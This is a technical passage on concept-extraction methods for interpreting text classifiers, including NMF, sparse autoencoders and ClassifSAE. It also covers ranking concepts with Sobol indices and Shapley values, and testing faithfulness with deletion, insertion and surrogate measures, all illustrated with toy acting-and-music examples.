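The first direction is what the excerpts share, and the second is a contrast between them. If the first excerpt praises the acting and the second praises the music, the contrast is roughly "acting rather than music". Someone who read only the excerpts with the highest coefficients would name it "acting" and miss half of its meaning. Having a single answer is convenient, but it results from requiring the directions to be at right angles, and the classifier's own patterns may not be.

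Signed coefficients also make it harder to say that a concept is absent. In NMF, a coefficient of zero means that the concept contributes nothing to the excerpt, whereas in PCA it means that the excerpt is average in that direction. Setting a PCA coefficient to zero therefore makes the excerpt more typical rather than removing a concept from it.

Semi-NMF keeps a clear zero but gives up some uniqueness. In the earlier table of acting and music excerpts, NMF had only one exact solution, with directions (2, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). Semi-NMF can also use (2, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 1). The excerpt that only praised the acting, with activation (4, 0, 2), then has a coefficient of 2 for both directions:

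(4, 0, 2) = 2 × (2, −1, 0) + 2 × (0, 1, 1)

The second direction is still the one we called "music", so this solution assigns music to a sentence that never mentions it. Anyone who uses Semi-NMF to avoid retraining the classifier has even more reason to check whether different starting points give the same concepts.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns many more directions than NMF usually does but uses only a few of them for each activation. It is a small network with two parts. The encoder turns an activation *a* into coefficients *z*, and the decoder uses them to rebuild the activation:

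*z* = σ(*Ea* + *b*)

*â* = *Dz* + *c*

*E* and *D* are tables of weights, and *b* and *c* are lists of constants. Each column of *D* is a concept direction, which researchers usually call a feature. The function σ makes most of the coefficients zero. In the TopK version, it keeps only the *k* largest. An older version uses a ReLU and penalizes the total size of the coefficients:

minimize ‖*a* − *â*‖² + λ(|*z*₁| + |*z*₂| + …)

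A larger λ pushes more coefficients to zero but makes the reconstruction worse. TopK SAEs don't need this penalty because *k* fixes the number of active features. Their training objective usually includes another term to revive dead features, which no longer activate on any input.

A large set of features is useful because rare topics can have their own. With 20 NMF concepts, a topic that few reviews discuss, such as costumes, will probably share a direction with something else. An SAE with thousands of features can have one for costumes, but someone then has to find it.

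In *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification*, Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues (2025) adapted a TopK SAE to this problem. Their method, ClassifSAE, uses one activation per text, taken from the marker in models like BERT and from the token just before the label in models that generate text. ClassifSAE adds two things to the standard SAE.

The first is a simple classifier that takes only a small subset of the features as input. It is trained to reproduce the language model's predicted labels. This concentrates the information relevant to the label in the subset, while the other features help rebuild the activation. After training, only the features in the subset count as concepts.

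The second addition is a penalty on features that are active in too many texts. TopK limits how many features each text uses, but the same few features could still be active almost everywhere. Le Bail and colleagues set a target of at most 10% of the texts. The complete objective is

loss = 0.01 × reconstruction loss + 1 × label loss + 0.01 × activation-rate penalty

They tested the method on four datasets: AG News (news articles in four topics), IMDB (film reviews), and two collections of tweets, one labelled for offensive language and the other for sentiment. The seven language models ranged in size from BERT to Llama 3.1, which has 8 billion weights. They compared the method with ICA, a standard TopK SAE, ConceptSHAP and HI-Concept. ConceptSHAP looks for concepts that are sufficient to recover the model's predictions, and HI-Concept extends it by rewarding concepts whose removal changes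 the predictions. Each method had to find 20 concepts.

The table gives the lowest and highest results among the seven models, after averaging over the four datasets. The last column gives the similarity between texts that activate the same concept, as scored by a separate sentence-comparison model. Zero means these texts are no more alike than random pairs from the same dataset.

| Method | Labels unchanged after rebuilding activations | Labels changed by removing a concept, where active | Texts in which a concept is active | Similarity of those texts |
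|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICA | 93.6–99.8% | 2.4–3.7% | 100% | 0.01–0.06 |
| ConceptSHAP | 89.2–98.0% | 0.5–6.6% | 22.5–37.6% | 0.19–0.39 |
| HI-Concept | 98.3–99.7% | 7.3–33.8% | 39.2–61.8% | 0.06–0.20 |
| Standard SAE | 88.9–98.5% | 2.0–16.0% | 18.4–44.6% | 0.06–0.31 |
| ClassifSAE | 95.9–98.4% | 9.9–17.6% | 8.1–10.1% | 0.35–0.47 |

ClassifSAE's concepts were the most selective, and the texts that activated each concept were, on average, the most similar to each other. HI-Concept's usually had more influence where they were active, as we would expect from its training objective.

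The influence figures count only the texts in which a concept is active. Le Bail and colleagues chose this measure to avoid penalizing rare concepts, which is reasonable, but it makes ICA look weaker than it is. An average ClassifSAE concept in BERT is active in 9.5% of texts, and removing it changes the label in 9.9% of those, or roughly 1% of all texts. Removing an ICA concept changes 2.5% of all labels. ClassifSAE is therefore better at finding concepts that matter to particular texts, while ICA's concepts change more labels across the dataset.

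ClassifSAE's average advantage in the last column comes from news and tweets. On IMDB film reviews, the similarity scores before standardization were between about 0.29 and 0.31 for every method and model, and with BERT the standard SAE scored slightly higher than ClassifSAE. We therefore can't assume that ClassifSAE would find clearer concepts than other methods in the film reviews on which Jourdan and colleagues tested COCKATIEL.

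On AG News, a Pythia model classified a report on Lithuania's basketball victory over the United States as world news instead of sport. ClassifSAE found three active concepts. Two belonged to sport, but the third, associated with world news, responded strongly to "AFP", the name of a news agency. Le Bail and colleagues suggest that this concept led to the error, probably because the agency's name was common in the world news articles. A list of topics drawn up by people would not have included a concept for the agency's name.

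*Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) presents SAEfarer, a visual tool for searching for errors of this kind. The paper's example uses BERT on AG News, with an SAE that has 6,144 features, of which eight can be active for each token. A user can pick a type of error, such as technology articles that the model classified as business, and sort the features by how often that error occurs in the articles that activate them. Sorting makes thousands of features manageable, but it only finds correlations, so a feature could rank high because it responds to articles that are difficult for some other reason.

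In a pilot study, five doctoral students who worked on interpretability each explored the AG News model for 30 minutes. They generally liked the tool, but some doubted the quality of the SAEs because they couldn't interpret certain features or reproduce their behaviour with their own examples. They also wanted to see whole articles, since they often couldn't tell from a short extract whether the model or the human label was wrong.

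### One concept per word, across layers

A single idea can also be split across several SAE features, so an analyst has to decide which ones to combine. Garg, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models*, avoided this by assigning each word to exactly one of 400 concept vectors. Their network replaces a word's activation from a lower layer with a nearby concept vector, then uses that vector to predict the activations at a higher layer (layers 8 and 12 in BERT and RoBERTa). This is meant to capture what the model computes between the two layers. But the network also receives the original lower-layer activations when it makes its prediction, so the concept vectors don't have to carry all of the information.

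Garg and colleagues tested the concepts on four language models and three datasets. For each text, they removed the concept of its most important word and measured how well a separately trained classifier could still predict the label. Their method caused the largest drop in accuracy in 5 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with 3 for LACOAT's clustering. On film reviews with RoBERTa, accuracy fell to about 6%. A classifier without the relevant information would get around half of the reviews right, so removing the concept must have reversed most of the answers. A version that used only the lower layer did almost as well, reducing accuracy to 6.3%, so the second layer added very little in this case.

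Fourteen annotators guessed the model's labels for 19 film reviews from word clouds alone. They were right 78% of the time with the new method's concepts and 54% with clustering, which is close to chance. The reviews were well chosen, with similar numbers of correct and incorrect predictions, but 19 are too few to estimate how large the advantage would be elsewhere.

### Different seeds, different features

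With NMF, a new random seed can lead to new concepts, and SAEs have the same problem on a larger scale. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. For an SAE with 131,000 features on one part of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. Paulo and Belrose found the same pattern in three language models and several types of SAE. TopK SAEs were less stable than ReLU SAEs, even at the same sparsity.

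Paulo and Belrose conclude that SAE features are a useful way to divide up the activations rather than a complete list of what the model uses. The lack of a review-length feature in one SAE is weak evidence that the classifier ignores length, because an SAE trained with another seed might have one.

More recent work suggests that features that change between training runs matter less. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in an independently trained SAE. The stable features carried most of the information needed to rebuild the activations and preserve the model's predictions. Unstable features had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare details of wording.

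Groups of the unstable features still covered the same region of activation space in different runs, but each run divided the region differently. Similarly, the two NMF solutions for (2, 1) and (1, 2) use different pairs of directions, but both pairs span the same plane. Removing both concepts has the same effect in either solution, while removing only one does not. An analyst may therefore still be able to measure the influence of a group when its individual features don't recur.

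It is unclear how much of this applies to ClassifSAE. It uses the less stable TopK design, and Le Bail and colleagues report their main results for a single seed. But its SAEs are far smaller than the one with 131,000 features, and the 20 concepts it keeps are chosen because they help predict the label, so they may be among the more stable ones. Retraining the SAE with several seeds and matching the 20 concepts across runs would show how stable they are, and each run takes only a few minutes for small classifiers.

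### Choosing a method

The table compares the methods in the settings researchers have used for text. The last column refers to a second run on the same activations.

| Method | Unit of text | Number of concepts | Several concepts per unit? | Same concepts in a second run? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical clustering | Word, or whole text via the marker | 400 to 1,000 | No | Yes |
| PCA and SVD | Any | At most the length of the activation | Yes, with signs | Yes, apart from signs and ties |
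| ICA | Any | At most the length of the activation | Yes, with signs | Depends on the starting point |
| NMF and Semi-NMF | Sentence or review in COCKATIEL | 10 to 20 in COCKATIEL | Yes, without negative amounts | Depends on the starting point |
| SAE | Token, or whole text in ClassifSAE | Thousands, of which ClassifSAE keeps 20 | Yes, but only a few | Often not |
| Cross-layer discrete concepts | Word | 400 | No | Depends on the seed |

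A "yes" in the last column is a limited advantage. Hierarchical clustering always gives the same result for the same activations, but analysts usually have to sample the words first, and a different sample can produce different clusters. Sajjad and colleagues report consistent results when they changed the news data and the number of clusters. This supports their overall percentages, but individual clusters may still have changed.

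Sampling is necessary because hierarchical clustering needs so much memory. According to Sajjad and colleagues, clustering 200,000 activations of 768 numbers each takes about 400 gigabytes. K-means needs much less memory, but Yu and colleagues point out that it assumes round clusters. They also found that clusters from fewer than 1,000 training texts lacked coherence, so clustering isn't a good choice for very small datasets.

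SAEs take less time to train than their size suggests if they only have to cover one classification task. On AG News, ClassifSAE took about two and a half minutes to train for BERT and 14 minutes for Llama, compared with 11 and 84 minutes for HI-Concept. ClassifSAE needs roughly 10,000 to 100,000 example texts. Large general-purpose SAEs can take hours, as Poché and colleagues note, while PCA or SVD on 10,000 activations usually takes seconds.

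For a short list of themes in film reviews, NMF is a sensible choice if the classifier has non-negative activations, and Semi-NMF is the closest substitute if it doesn't. SVD is a quick way to check how many directions are needed to describe the activations, but its contrasts are harder to name. Clustering is better for finding out how the model interprets a particular word. An SAE makes most sense when the analyst has plenty of text and suspects that the classifier relies on something rare, like the name of a news agency. If several methods seem suitable, the analyst can compare them using ConSim, a measure of how useful the resulting explanations are, which is included in Poché and colleagues' library.

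## Ranking concepts by influence and testing the ranking

NMF searches for directions that reconstruct the activations and does not use the classification head. A concept can therefore make up much of an activation without affecting the predicted label. As Le Bail and colleagues point out, later layers can discard information that an earlier layer contains.

The toy model with an acting direction of (2, 0, 1) and a music direction of (0, 1, 1) shows how this can happen. Suppose the head scores each review by adding the first and third numbers in its activation and subtracting the second, with a higher score meaning a more positive review. Each unit of acting raises the score by 2 − 0 + 1 = 3, but each unit of music changes it by 0 − 1 + 1 = 0. NMF needs the music direction to rebuild the activation of "The music gave me goosebumps", but removing that direction would not change the label the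 head gives any review.

The analyst has to change the amount of the concept and see how the output changes. Reading the excerpts wouldn't reveal this, because they would all praise the music.

### The total Sobol index

Jourdan and colleagues rank concepts by the total Sobol index. It comes from sensitivity analysis, the study of how a model's output responds to changes in its inputs. For a single excerpt, the calculation goes like this:

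1. For each concept, draw a random number between 0 and 1, called a mask.
2. Multiply each concept coefficient by its mask. A mask of 0 removes the concept, and a mask of 1 leaves it as it was.
3. Rebuild the activation from the reduced coefficients.
4. Run the head on the rebuilt activation and record the output.
5. Repeat this with many sets of masks, and work out how much of the variance in the output involves each mask.

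If *u* is the list of coefficients, *m* the list of masks and *c* the head, the output is

*Y* = *c*((*u* ⊙ *m*)*W*ᵀ)

where ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The total index of concept *i* is

*T*ᵢ = E[Var(*Y* | all masks except *m*ᵢ)] / Var(*Y*)

The numerator is the variance of *Y* when only *m*ᵢ varies and every other mask is fixed, averaged over the possible values of the other masks. A concept with an index of 0 has no effect on the output, whatever values the other masks take. An index of 1 means that all of the variation in the output involves this concept.

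Jourdan and colleagues derive the index from the Hoeffding decomposition, which splits *Y* into a constant, a part for each mask alone, a part for each pair of masks, and so on up to a part that depends on all of them. The parts are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the variance of *Y*. A concept's total index is the share of this variance that comes from all the parts that include its mask. With 20 concepts there are 2²⁰ parts, or just over a million, but the formula gives this share directly, without the need to calculate each part.

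### Two worked cases

Suppose the masks are uniform, meaning that every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Each mask then has a variance of 1/12.

For the first case, change the toy head so that it adds the first and third numbers and ignores the second. A unit of acting is still worth 3, but a unit of music is now worth 1. The excerpt "Lovely acting and a lovely score" contains one unit of each, so

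*Y* = 3*m*₁ + *m*₂

Var(*Y*) = 9/12 + 1/12 = 10/12

Acting accounts for 9/12 of this and music for 1/12, so their total indices are 0.9 and 0.1.

Acting adds three times as much to the score as music does, but its index is nine times as high, because variance depends on the square of the contribution. Squaring makes a few concepts look more dominant than they are. If three of 20 concepts add 4 points each to the score and the other 17 add 1 point each, the top three account for 41% of the score but 74% of the variance. Jourdan and colleagues report that three concepts per class dominate in RoBERTa, and squaring may exaggerate that dominance.

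In the second case, each concept matters only to the extent that the other is present:

*Y* = *m*₁*m*₂

The Hoeffding decomposition of this output is

*m*₁*m*₂ = 1/4 + ½(*m*₁ − ½) + ½(*m*₂ − ½) + (*m*₁ − ½)(*m*₂ − ½)

The two middle terms have a variance of 1/48 each and the last has a variance of 1/144, for a total of 7/144. Each concept alone therefore accounts for 3/7 of the variance, and their interaction for 1/7. The total index of each concept includes the interaction, so both get 3/7 + 1/7 = 4/7. The two indices add up to 8/7 because the interaction counts twice. Total indices are therefore percentages of a whole only when the concepts don't interact.

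### What the index leaves out

The index does not show whether a concept raises or lowers the score. If music lowered the score instead of raising it, the output would be 3*m*₁ − *m*₂, and the indices would still be 0.9 and 0.1. A concept that ranks high for the positive class, such as "stale material", may therefore push reviews towards a negative label. To find out, the analyst can remove the concept and check whether the score goes up or down.

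The index also doesn't show whether a high score requires both concepts or only one of them. Suppose either good acting or good music is enough, so that *Y* = *m*₁ + *m*₂ − *m*₁*m*₂. This equals 1 − (1 − *m*₁)(1 − *m*₂), which has the same structure as the product above, so both indices are again 4/7.

To rank the concepts of a whole class, an analyst has to combine the results for many excerpts, and averaging the indices can give a misleading ranking. In the excerpt with *Y* = 3*m*₁ + *m*₂, acting has an index of 0.9 and music has 0.1. A second excerpt might contain no acting and only a trace of music, so that *Y* = 0.01*m*₂. Music has an index of 1 there, because it causes all of the tiny variation. The averages are 0.45 for acting and 0.55 for music, which puts music first. Adding up the variances over all excerpts before dividing keeps acting at about 0.9.

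Rare concepts create the opposite difficulty, so Le Bail and colleagues counted only the texts where a concept is active. They took this idea from causal statistics, which separates a treatment's average effect on everyone from its effect on those who received it.

### Estimating the index

For a real head, the analyst estimates the index from a sample of masks. Jourdan and colleagues use the Jansen estimator. It starts with *N* sets of masks and the output *Y*ⱼ for each set. For concept *i*, it replaces only the *i*th mask in every set with a fresh draw and runs the head again, which gives a second output *Y*ⱼ⁽ⁱ⁾. The estimate is

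*T*ᵢ ≈ [(1/2*N*) Σⱼ (*Y*ⱼ − *Y*ⱼ⁽ⁱ⁾)²] / Var(*Y*)

The ½ is there because the squared difference between two independent draws averages twice their variance. We can check this with *Y* = 3*m*₁ + *m*₂. Redrawing *m*₁ changes the output by three times the difference between two uniform numbers. The average squared change is 9 × 2/12 = 1.5, and half of that is 9/12, as before.

The method needs *N* runs for the original masks and another *N* for each of the *r* concepts, or *N*(*r* + 1) in total. With 1,000 sets of masks and 20 concepts, this is 21,000 runs per excerpt. This is practical in COCKATIEL because each run involves only the end of the head, not the transformer. If the concepts came from an earlier layer, every run would have to go through all the layers after it.

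*A comprehensive comparison of total-order estimators for global sensitivity analysis* (2020) found that Jansen's estimator and two others were consistently robust. How well the estimators performed depended mostly on the function under study and the sampling design.

Jourdan and colleagues also replace ordinary random masks with quasi-random ones. Random points clump and leave gaps, so some combinations of masks appear too often and others not at all. A quasi-random sequence spreads its points more evenly, which makes the estimates settle faster and vary less, so fewer runs are needed. With ordinary random sampling, halving the error takes about four times as many masks.

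All this sampling may be unnecessary for COCKATIEL's own setting, where each class score is just a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation. If *k*ᵢ is the amount that concept *i* adds to the score in a given excerpt, then

*Y* = constant + *k*₁*m*₁ + *k*₂*m*₂ + … + *k*ᵣ*m*ᵣ

*T*ᵢ = *k*ᵢ² / (*k*₁² + *k*₂² + … + *k*ᵣ²)

There are no interactions between concepts, and one multiplication per concept gives the exact answer. Sampling becomes useful when the concepts come from an earlier layer or when *Y* is a probability, since the step from scores to probabilities isn't linear.

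### Gradients and Shapley values

The gradient with respect to a concept's coefficient is, on its own, a poor basis for ranking NMF concepts because it depends on the arbitrary scale of the concept direction. Multiplying the gradient by the coefficient cancels out that scale.

TCAV scores, which ACE uses to rank concepts, don't measure how strongly a concept influences the class at the last layer. The class score there is a weighted sum, so a step along a concept direction raises it in every excerpt or in none, and the TCAV score is always 100% or 0%. In the toy model with *Y* = 3*m*₁ + *m*₂, acting and music would both get 100%.

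Shapley values come from game theory. When concepts are added one at a time, the change in output from each concept depends on the order, so a concept's Shapley value is its average effect over all possible orders. The values add up to the total change in the output. Calculating them exactly requires the output for every subset of concepts, and 20 concepts have over a million subsets, so analysts usually estimate the values from a sample.

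The table compares these measures for an excerpt with two concepts at full strength. Each cell gives the value for concept 1, then for concept 2.

| Output | Gradient × coefficient | Effect of removing the concept | Shapley value | Total Sobol index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3*m*₁ + *m*₂ | 3 and 1 | 3 and 1 | 3 and 1 | 0.9 and 0.1 |
| 3*m*₁ − *m*₂ | 3 and −1 | 3 and −1 | 3 and −1 | 0.9 and 0.1 |
| *m*₁*m*₂ | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | ½ and ½ | 4/7 and 4/7 |
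| *m*₁ + *m*₂ − *m*₁*m*₂ | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | ½ and ½ | 4/7 and 4/7 |
| min(1, 2*m*₁) + ½*m*₂ | 0 and ½ | 1 and ½ | 1 and ½ | 5/6 and 1/6 |

When the output is a weighted sum, all four measures rank an excerpt's concepts in the same order if we ignore the signs. If we keep the signs, a concept with a strong negative effect ranks near the top by Sobol index and at the bottom by the other three.

With other outputs, the order can differ even when every effect is positive. In the last row, concept 1 reaches its full effect at half strength. Its gradient at full strength is therefore zero, which ranks it below concept 2, while the other measures rank it first. This can easily happen when the output is a probability. If a classifier already gives a review a 99.9% probability of being positive, a little more or less praise hardly changes that probability, so the gradients are close to zero. When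 either concept is sufficient on its own, as in the fourth row, removing just one has no effect, and only the Shapley values and the Sobol index assign the concepts any influence.

ConceptSHAP instead applies Shapley values to completeness, the share of the model's accuracy above random guessing that a program can recover from the concepts alone. Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, describe ConceptSHAP as a method that finds concepts with a high completeness score. Suppose acting alone recovers 60%, music alone 50% and both together 70%. Acting adds 60 points if it comes first and 20 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 40. Music adds 50 or 10, so its value is 30.

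A ranking based on accuracy can differ from one based on scores, because accuracy changes only when a predicted label changes. A concept that makes the model more confident about reviews it already classifies correctly could have a high Sobol index and no effect on completeness. Which ranking to use depends on whether we want to know which concepts change the model's scores or which ones it needs to label reviews correctly.

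### The deletion and insertion test

Jourdan and colleagues tested COCKATIEL's ranking on IMDB, a collection of 50,000 film reviews, half positive and half negative. In the deletion test, they removed the concepts one at a time, starting with the highest-ranked, and tracked the class score, which should fall quickly if the ranking is good. In the insertion test, they started with no concepts and added them in the same order. The score should then rise quickly if the ranking is good. They ran both tests on ten sets of 10,000 reviews and compared the Sobol order with its reverse and with a random order.

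The Sobol order did better than the random order in both tests and much better than the reversed one. This is evidence that the index contains some information about influence, but these baselines are easy to beat. The reversed order removes the least influential concepts first, so almost any sensible ranking would do better. A ranking by size, meaning how much of the activation each concept accounts for, would be a more informative baseline because it doesn't use the head. Large concepts tend to change the score more when we remove them. If a ranking by size did as well as the Sobol order, the index would add little.

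Another useful comparison would be the gradient multiplied by the coefficient. In *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023) treat ranking concepts as a form of attribution, with concepts in place of words or pixels. They conclude that when the concepts come from the penultimate layer, four simple methods achieve the best possible scores for insertion, deletion and a third faithfulness measure: gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, removing one concept at a time, and RISE, which averages the output over random masks.

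The total Sobol index isn't one of the four, and a likely reason is that it has no sign. Suppose three concepts contribute 3, −2 and 1 to a score of 2. Removing them in Sobol order changes the score from 2 to −1, then to 1, then to 0. The second removal raises the score because that concept's contribution is negative. Ranking by signed contribution puts that concept last, so the score goes from 2 to −1, then to −2, then to 0, which is a better deletion curve.

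### What the test leaves open

The ranking and the test both reduce concept coefficients towards zero, rebuild the activation and run the head. If every concept has a positive effect on a review's score, removing the largest contributions first must lower the score as fast as possible, so the test mainly confirms that the researchers calculated the index correctly. But a single ranking for a class may not suit most of its reviews, and the curves may still give some evidence of whether it does.

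Editing the text would be a more independent test, because the edits don't rely on the factorization. If "chemistry between the leads" influences the classifier, rewriting a review so that it no longer praises the leads should lower the score by roughly the amount the concept coefficients predict. Such edits take work and can accidentally change other things about the review.

The test also leaves out whatever NMF failed to reconstruct. For the activation (2, 1, 3), the closest mixture of acting and music was about (2.22, 1.44, 2.56), with a squared error of only 3% of the activation's squared length. But the first toy head, which subtracts the second number, gives the real activation a score of 4 and the rebuilt one 3.33. A sixth of the score therefore belongs to no concept, and neither the ranking nor the deletion curve includes it.

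The missing part can be large. Fel and colleagues measured relative reconstruction errors of 0.57 to 0.75 for NMF on the penultimate layers of three image networks, averaged over ten classes. PCA did slightly better, with 0.54 to 0.73, and clustering did worse. A large error may not matter if the head doesn't use what is missing. Le Bail and colleagues compared five methods on text, and about 89% or more of the predicted labels stayed the same when the classifier used the rebuilt activations. Those methods didn't include NMF, which COCKATIEL uses, so we would need to measure the same figure for COCKATIEL.

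### Removing a concept from an activation

Kumar and Ahuja argue that deletion tests are unreliable in general, partly because it isn't clear what removing a concept means. For example, there are two reasonable ways to remove acting from the activation (2, 1, 2), which contains one unit of acting and one of music. We can set the acting coefficient to zero, which leaves (0, 1, 1), or subtract everything that lies along the acting direction, which leaves (−0.4, 1, 0.8). With the head that adds the first and third numbers, the score falls from 4 to 1 in the first case and to 0.4 in the second. The second method removes more because the acting and music directions overlap, so it also removes some of the music.

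The second result also contains a negative number, which a layer that ends in a ReLU can never produce. This illustrates Kumar and Ahuja's other objection, that removing a concept can create an activation unlike any the model computes for real text, and a complicated network may respond to it unpredictably. They cite earlier work in which researchers exploited this weakness by altering a model's behaviour on unrealistic inputs so that the explanations no longer revealed which features it used on real ones.

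Setting NMF coefficients to zero can produce unrealistic activations, even though it never creates negative numbers. When every mask is near zero, the activation is also close to zero, and probably no review produces one like it. Rebuilt activations differ from real ones even without masks. Fel and colleagues measured how far rebuilt activations were from the nearest real activation. For one of the three image networks, NMF scored 1.98, clustering 1.76 and PCA 2.44 (lower is better). For the other two, NMF and clustering had equal scores.

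How much unrealistic activations matter depends on the layer. At COCKATIEL's layer, the class score is a weighted sum, so even a strange activation can't make the head behave erratically, but the index can still be hard to interpret. Suppose every positive review contained the same amount of acting. Random masks would still vary the acting concept, so it could get the highest index even though it explains none of the differences between real positive reviews. Replacing a coefficient with values from other reviews, instead of zero, would be more realistic. Kumar and Ahuja note that averaging over realistic alternatives is more accurate but requires more computation.

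### Do faithfulness measures agree?

There are many ways to change a concept and measure the effect. Li, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations*, applied standards from psychological testing to find out which combinations are trustworthy measures of faithfulness. A good psychological test gives similar results when people take it twice or answer different halves of the questions, and its results agree with those of other tests for the same trait.

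They changed each concept by moving the activation a tiny step along the concept direction or by removing the concept completely, which meant subtracting everything along that direction, as in the second method in the example above. They then measured the effect on the model's error, its whole set of output probabilities, the score of the answer it predicted, or the score of the correct answer. This gave eight combinations, of which they used seven because one was too slow.

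Li and colleagues ran their main experiment on Pythia-70M, a small language model that predicts the next token. They took 100 concepts from a sparse autoencoder and 100 from single neurons, and tested each one on 327,680 tokens of text. All seven measures gave the same results when repeated. Six also gave consistent results on different parts of the data, with a reliability of at least 0.9, the usual minimum. The seventh, the effect of a tiny step on the model's error, fell below that minimum. They suggest that it was less consistent because training itself uses the gradient of the error.

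The remaining six measures agreed only moderately, with an average correlation of about 0.5. Li and colleagues used Kendall's τ, which depends on how often two measures put a pair of concepts in the same order. Without ties, a τ of 0.5 means that two measures order three pairs out of four the same way, compared with two out of four expected for unrelated measures. Disagreement on one pair in four is substantial when the goal is to determine which of two concepts matters more.

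Measures agreed more when they changed the concept in the same way or recorded the same kind of effect. This helps explain why Le Bail and colleagues found so little disagreement. They ranked the concept-finding methods by three measures of influence (changes in accuracy, in labels and in probabilities) and got the same order each time. But they removed concepts in the same way for all three measures, and they compared averages for whole methods, which vary less than results for single concepts.

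Li and colleagues confirmed their results on other layers and on GPT-2, but GPT-2 is also a small model that generates text. I expect the measures to agree somewhat better for a fine-tuned sentiment classifier, because it has only two classes and its output can change in fewer ways, but we don't know whether they do. An analyst who reports only one measure should still say which one, and can easily check whether the top concepts also rank highest under another.

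### Can the explanation predict the output?

Kumar and Ahuja propose a test without deletion, called Surrogate Faithfulness (SURF). It checks whether a simple formula can reproduce the model's output from the concept coefficients and the importance of each concept, which is the same information a person would see. For each class, the formula multiplies each coefficient by the importance of its concept and adds up the results.

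SURF and two earlier measures were first tested on an explanation that had to be right, because it consisted of the weights of the model's own final layer. The importances were then replaced with random numbers, and finally the concept directions were too. A sound measure should give a perfect result at first and worse results after each change.

An earlier measure from ICE, a method that also uses NMF on images, rebuilds the activation and runs the rest of the model. It doesn't use the importances, so it gave a perfect result even when they were random. The measure from ConceptSHAP trains a small network to rebuild the activation. In one version, the outputs matched only 9% of the model's labels with the correct explanation, but 98% with a fully random one. SURF correctly gave the random explanations worse scores. Its error in the predicted probabilities, where 0 is perfect, rose from 0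 to 0.862 with random importances and to 0.883 when the directions were random too.

Kumar and Ahuja then used SURF to compare seven concept-finding methods on an image classifier, with five concepts per class. A sparse autoencoder had the lowest error, 0.195. ICE had an error of 0.628, and CRAFT, the method most similar to COCKATIEL, had 0.878, about the same as the completely random explanation. Giving CRAFT more concepts improved it little or not at all. Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the methods is faithful to the final layer.

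CRAFT's result is better than it looks, because SURF's formula still picked the model's own label for 91% of the images, compared with 1% for the random explanation. SURF also uses the importances as weights, but total Sobol indices aren't designed for that. For *Y* = 3*m*₁ + *m*₂ with both concepts at full strength, the correct weights are 3 and 1 and the score is 4. With the indices 0.9 and 0.1 as weights, the formula gives 1, even though the concepts are in the right order. Kumar and Ahuja would reply that readers will use the published numbers to work out why the model gave its answer. That is a good reason to publish signed contributions alongside the indices, which takes no extra computation at the last layer.

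The other main cause Kumar and Ahuja identify is that CRAFT finds each class's concepts using only images from that class, and the formula then applies them to images from all the other classes. COCKATIEL has the same design, but a sentiment classifier has only two classes, so COCKATIEL's error could be quite different. Nobody has published a SURF score for COCKATIEL.

Random explanations succeed in ConceptSHAP's test because a few random mixtures of the numbers in an activation can preserve most of its information, which a trained network can learn to extract. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) found that image classifiers built on meaningless random concepts can be about as accurate as those built on real ones. They also prove that the information can be recovered exactly under certain conditions, such as when the activations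 occupy only a few dimensions and there are at least as many random concepts as dimensions.

COCKATIEL avoids the most obvious version of this problem because it doesn't train a new classifier on its concepts. But given the finding, we still can't take unchanged labels after rebuilding as evidence that the concepts are the right ones. Both of the earlier factorizations of (2, 1) and (1, 2) would keep every label, even though removing a concept has different effects in each. A useful control would be to fit coefficients for random non-negative directions, compute the Sobol indices and draw the deletion curves. If those curves fell as steeply as COCKATIEL's, we couldn't use the test to judge whether NMF had found the patterns that the classifier uses.

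## Working out what a concept means and naming it

To find out what an NMF concept means, the analyst reads the excerpts with the highest coefficients for it and looks for what they have in common.

Reading further down the list also helps. If the ten highest excerpts all praise the two leads, both "chemistry between the leads" and "good acting" would fit. A high coefficient on an excerpt that praises the villain would favour "good acting". Feldhus and Kopf also point out that a description can't go beyond what the dataset covers. For example, a concept that responds to any kind of disappointment will look like "disappointing film" to someone who has only film reviews to read.

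Most sentences contain more than one idea, so the analyst also needs to know which part of an excerpt accounts for its high coefficient.

### Removing words one at a time

Jourdan and colleagues answer this with occlusion, but they measure the change in a concept coefficient instead of the class score. For concept *k* and sentence *i*, it works like this:

1. Run the sentence through the model and compute its coefficient *U*ᵢᵏ, keeping *W* fixed.
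2. Replace element *j* of the sentence, which can be a word or a clause, with a zero.
3. Run the altered sentence through the model and compute the new coefficient *Ũ*ᵢ₋ⱼᵏ.
4. Subtract the new coefficient from the old one:

φ(*k*, *i*, *j*) = *U*ᵢᵏ − *Ũ*ᵢ₋ⱼᵏ

A positive φ means that the concept gets weaker without the element, and a negative φ means that it gets stronger. φ does not measure how the element affects the label.

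Occlusion needs 21 runs through the transformer for a 20-word sentence, and the same runs can be used for every concept. Jourdan and colleagues prefer it partly because other methods have to sample many combinations of missing words. They also cite earlier tests on BERT and an LSTM in which occlusion was more faithful than four gradient methods and a Sobol method. Those tests concerned the model's output, so they are only indirect evidence about concept coefficients.

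In the toy model, the acting direction is (2, 0, 1) and the music direction is (0, 1, 1). The sentence "Lovely acting and a lovely score" has the activation (2, 1, 2). Suppose removing the second "lovely" changes the activation to (2, 0.5, 1.5). The result depends on whether we fit the two concepts together or, as in the published formula, one at a time.

| | Acting before and after | φ for acting | Music before and after | φ for music |
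|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted together | 1 and 1 | 0 | 1 and 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Fitted one at a time | 1.2 and 1.1 | 0.1 | 1.5 and 1 | 0.5 |

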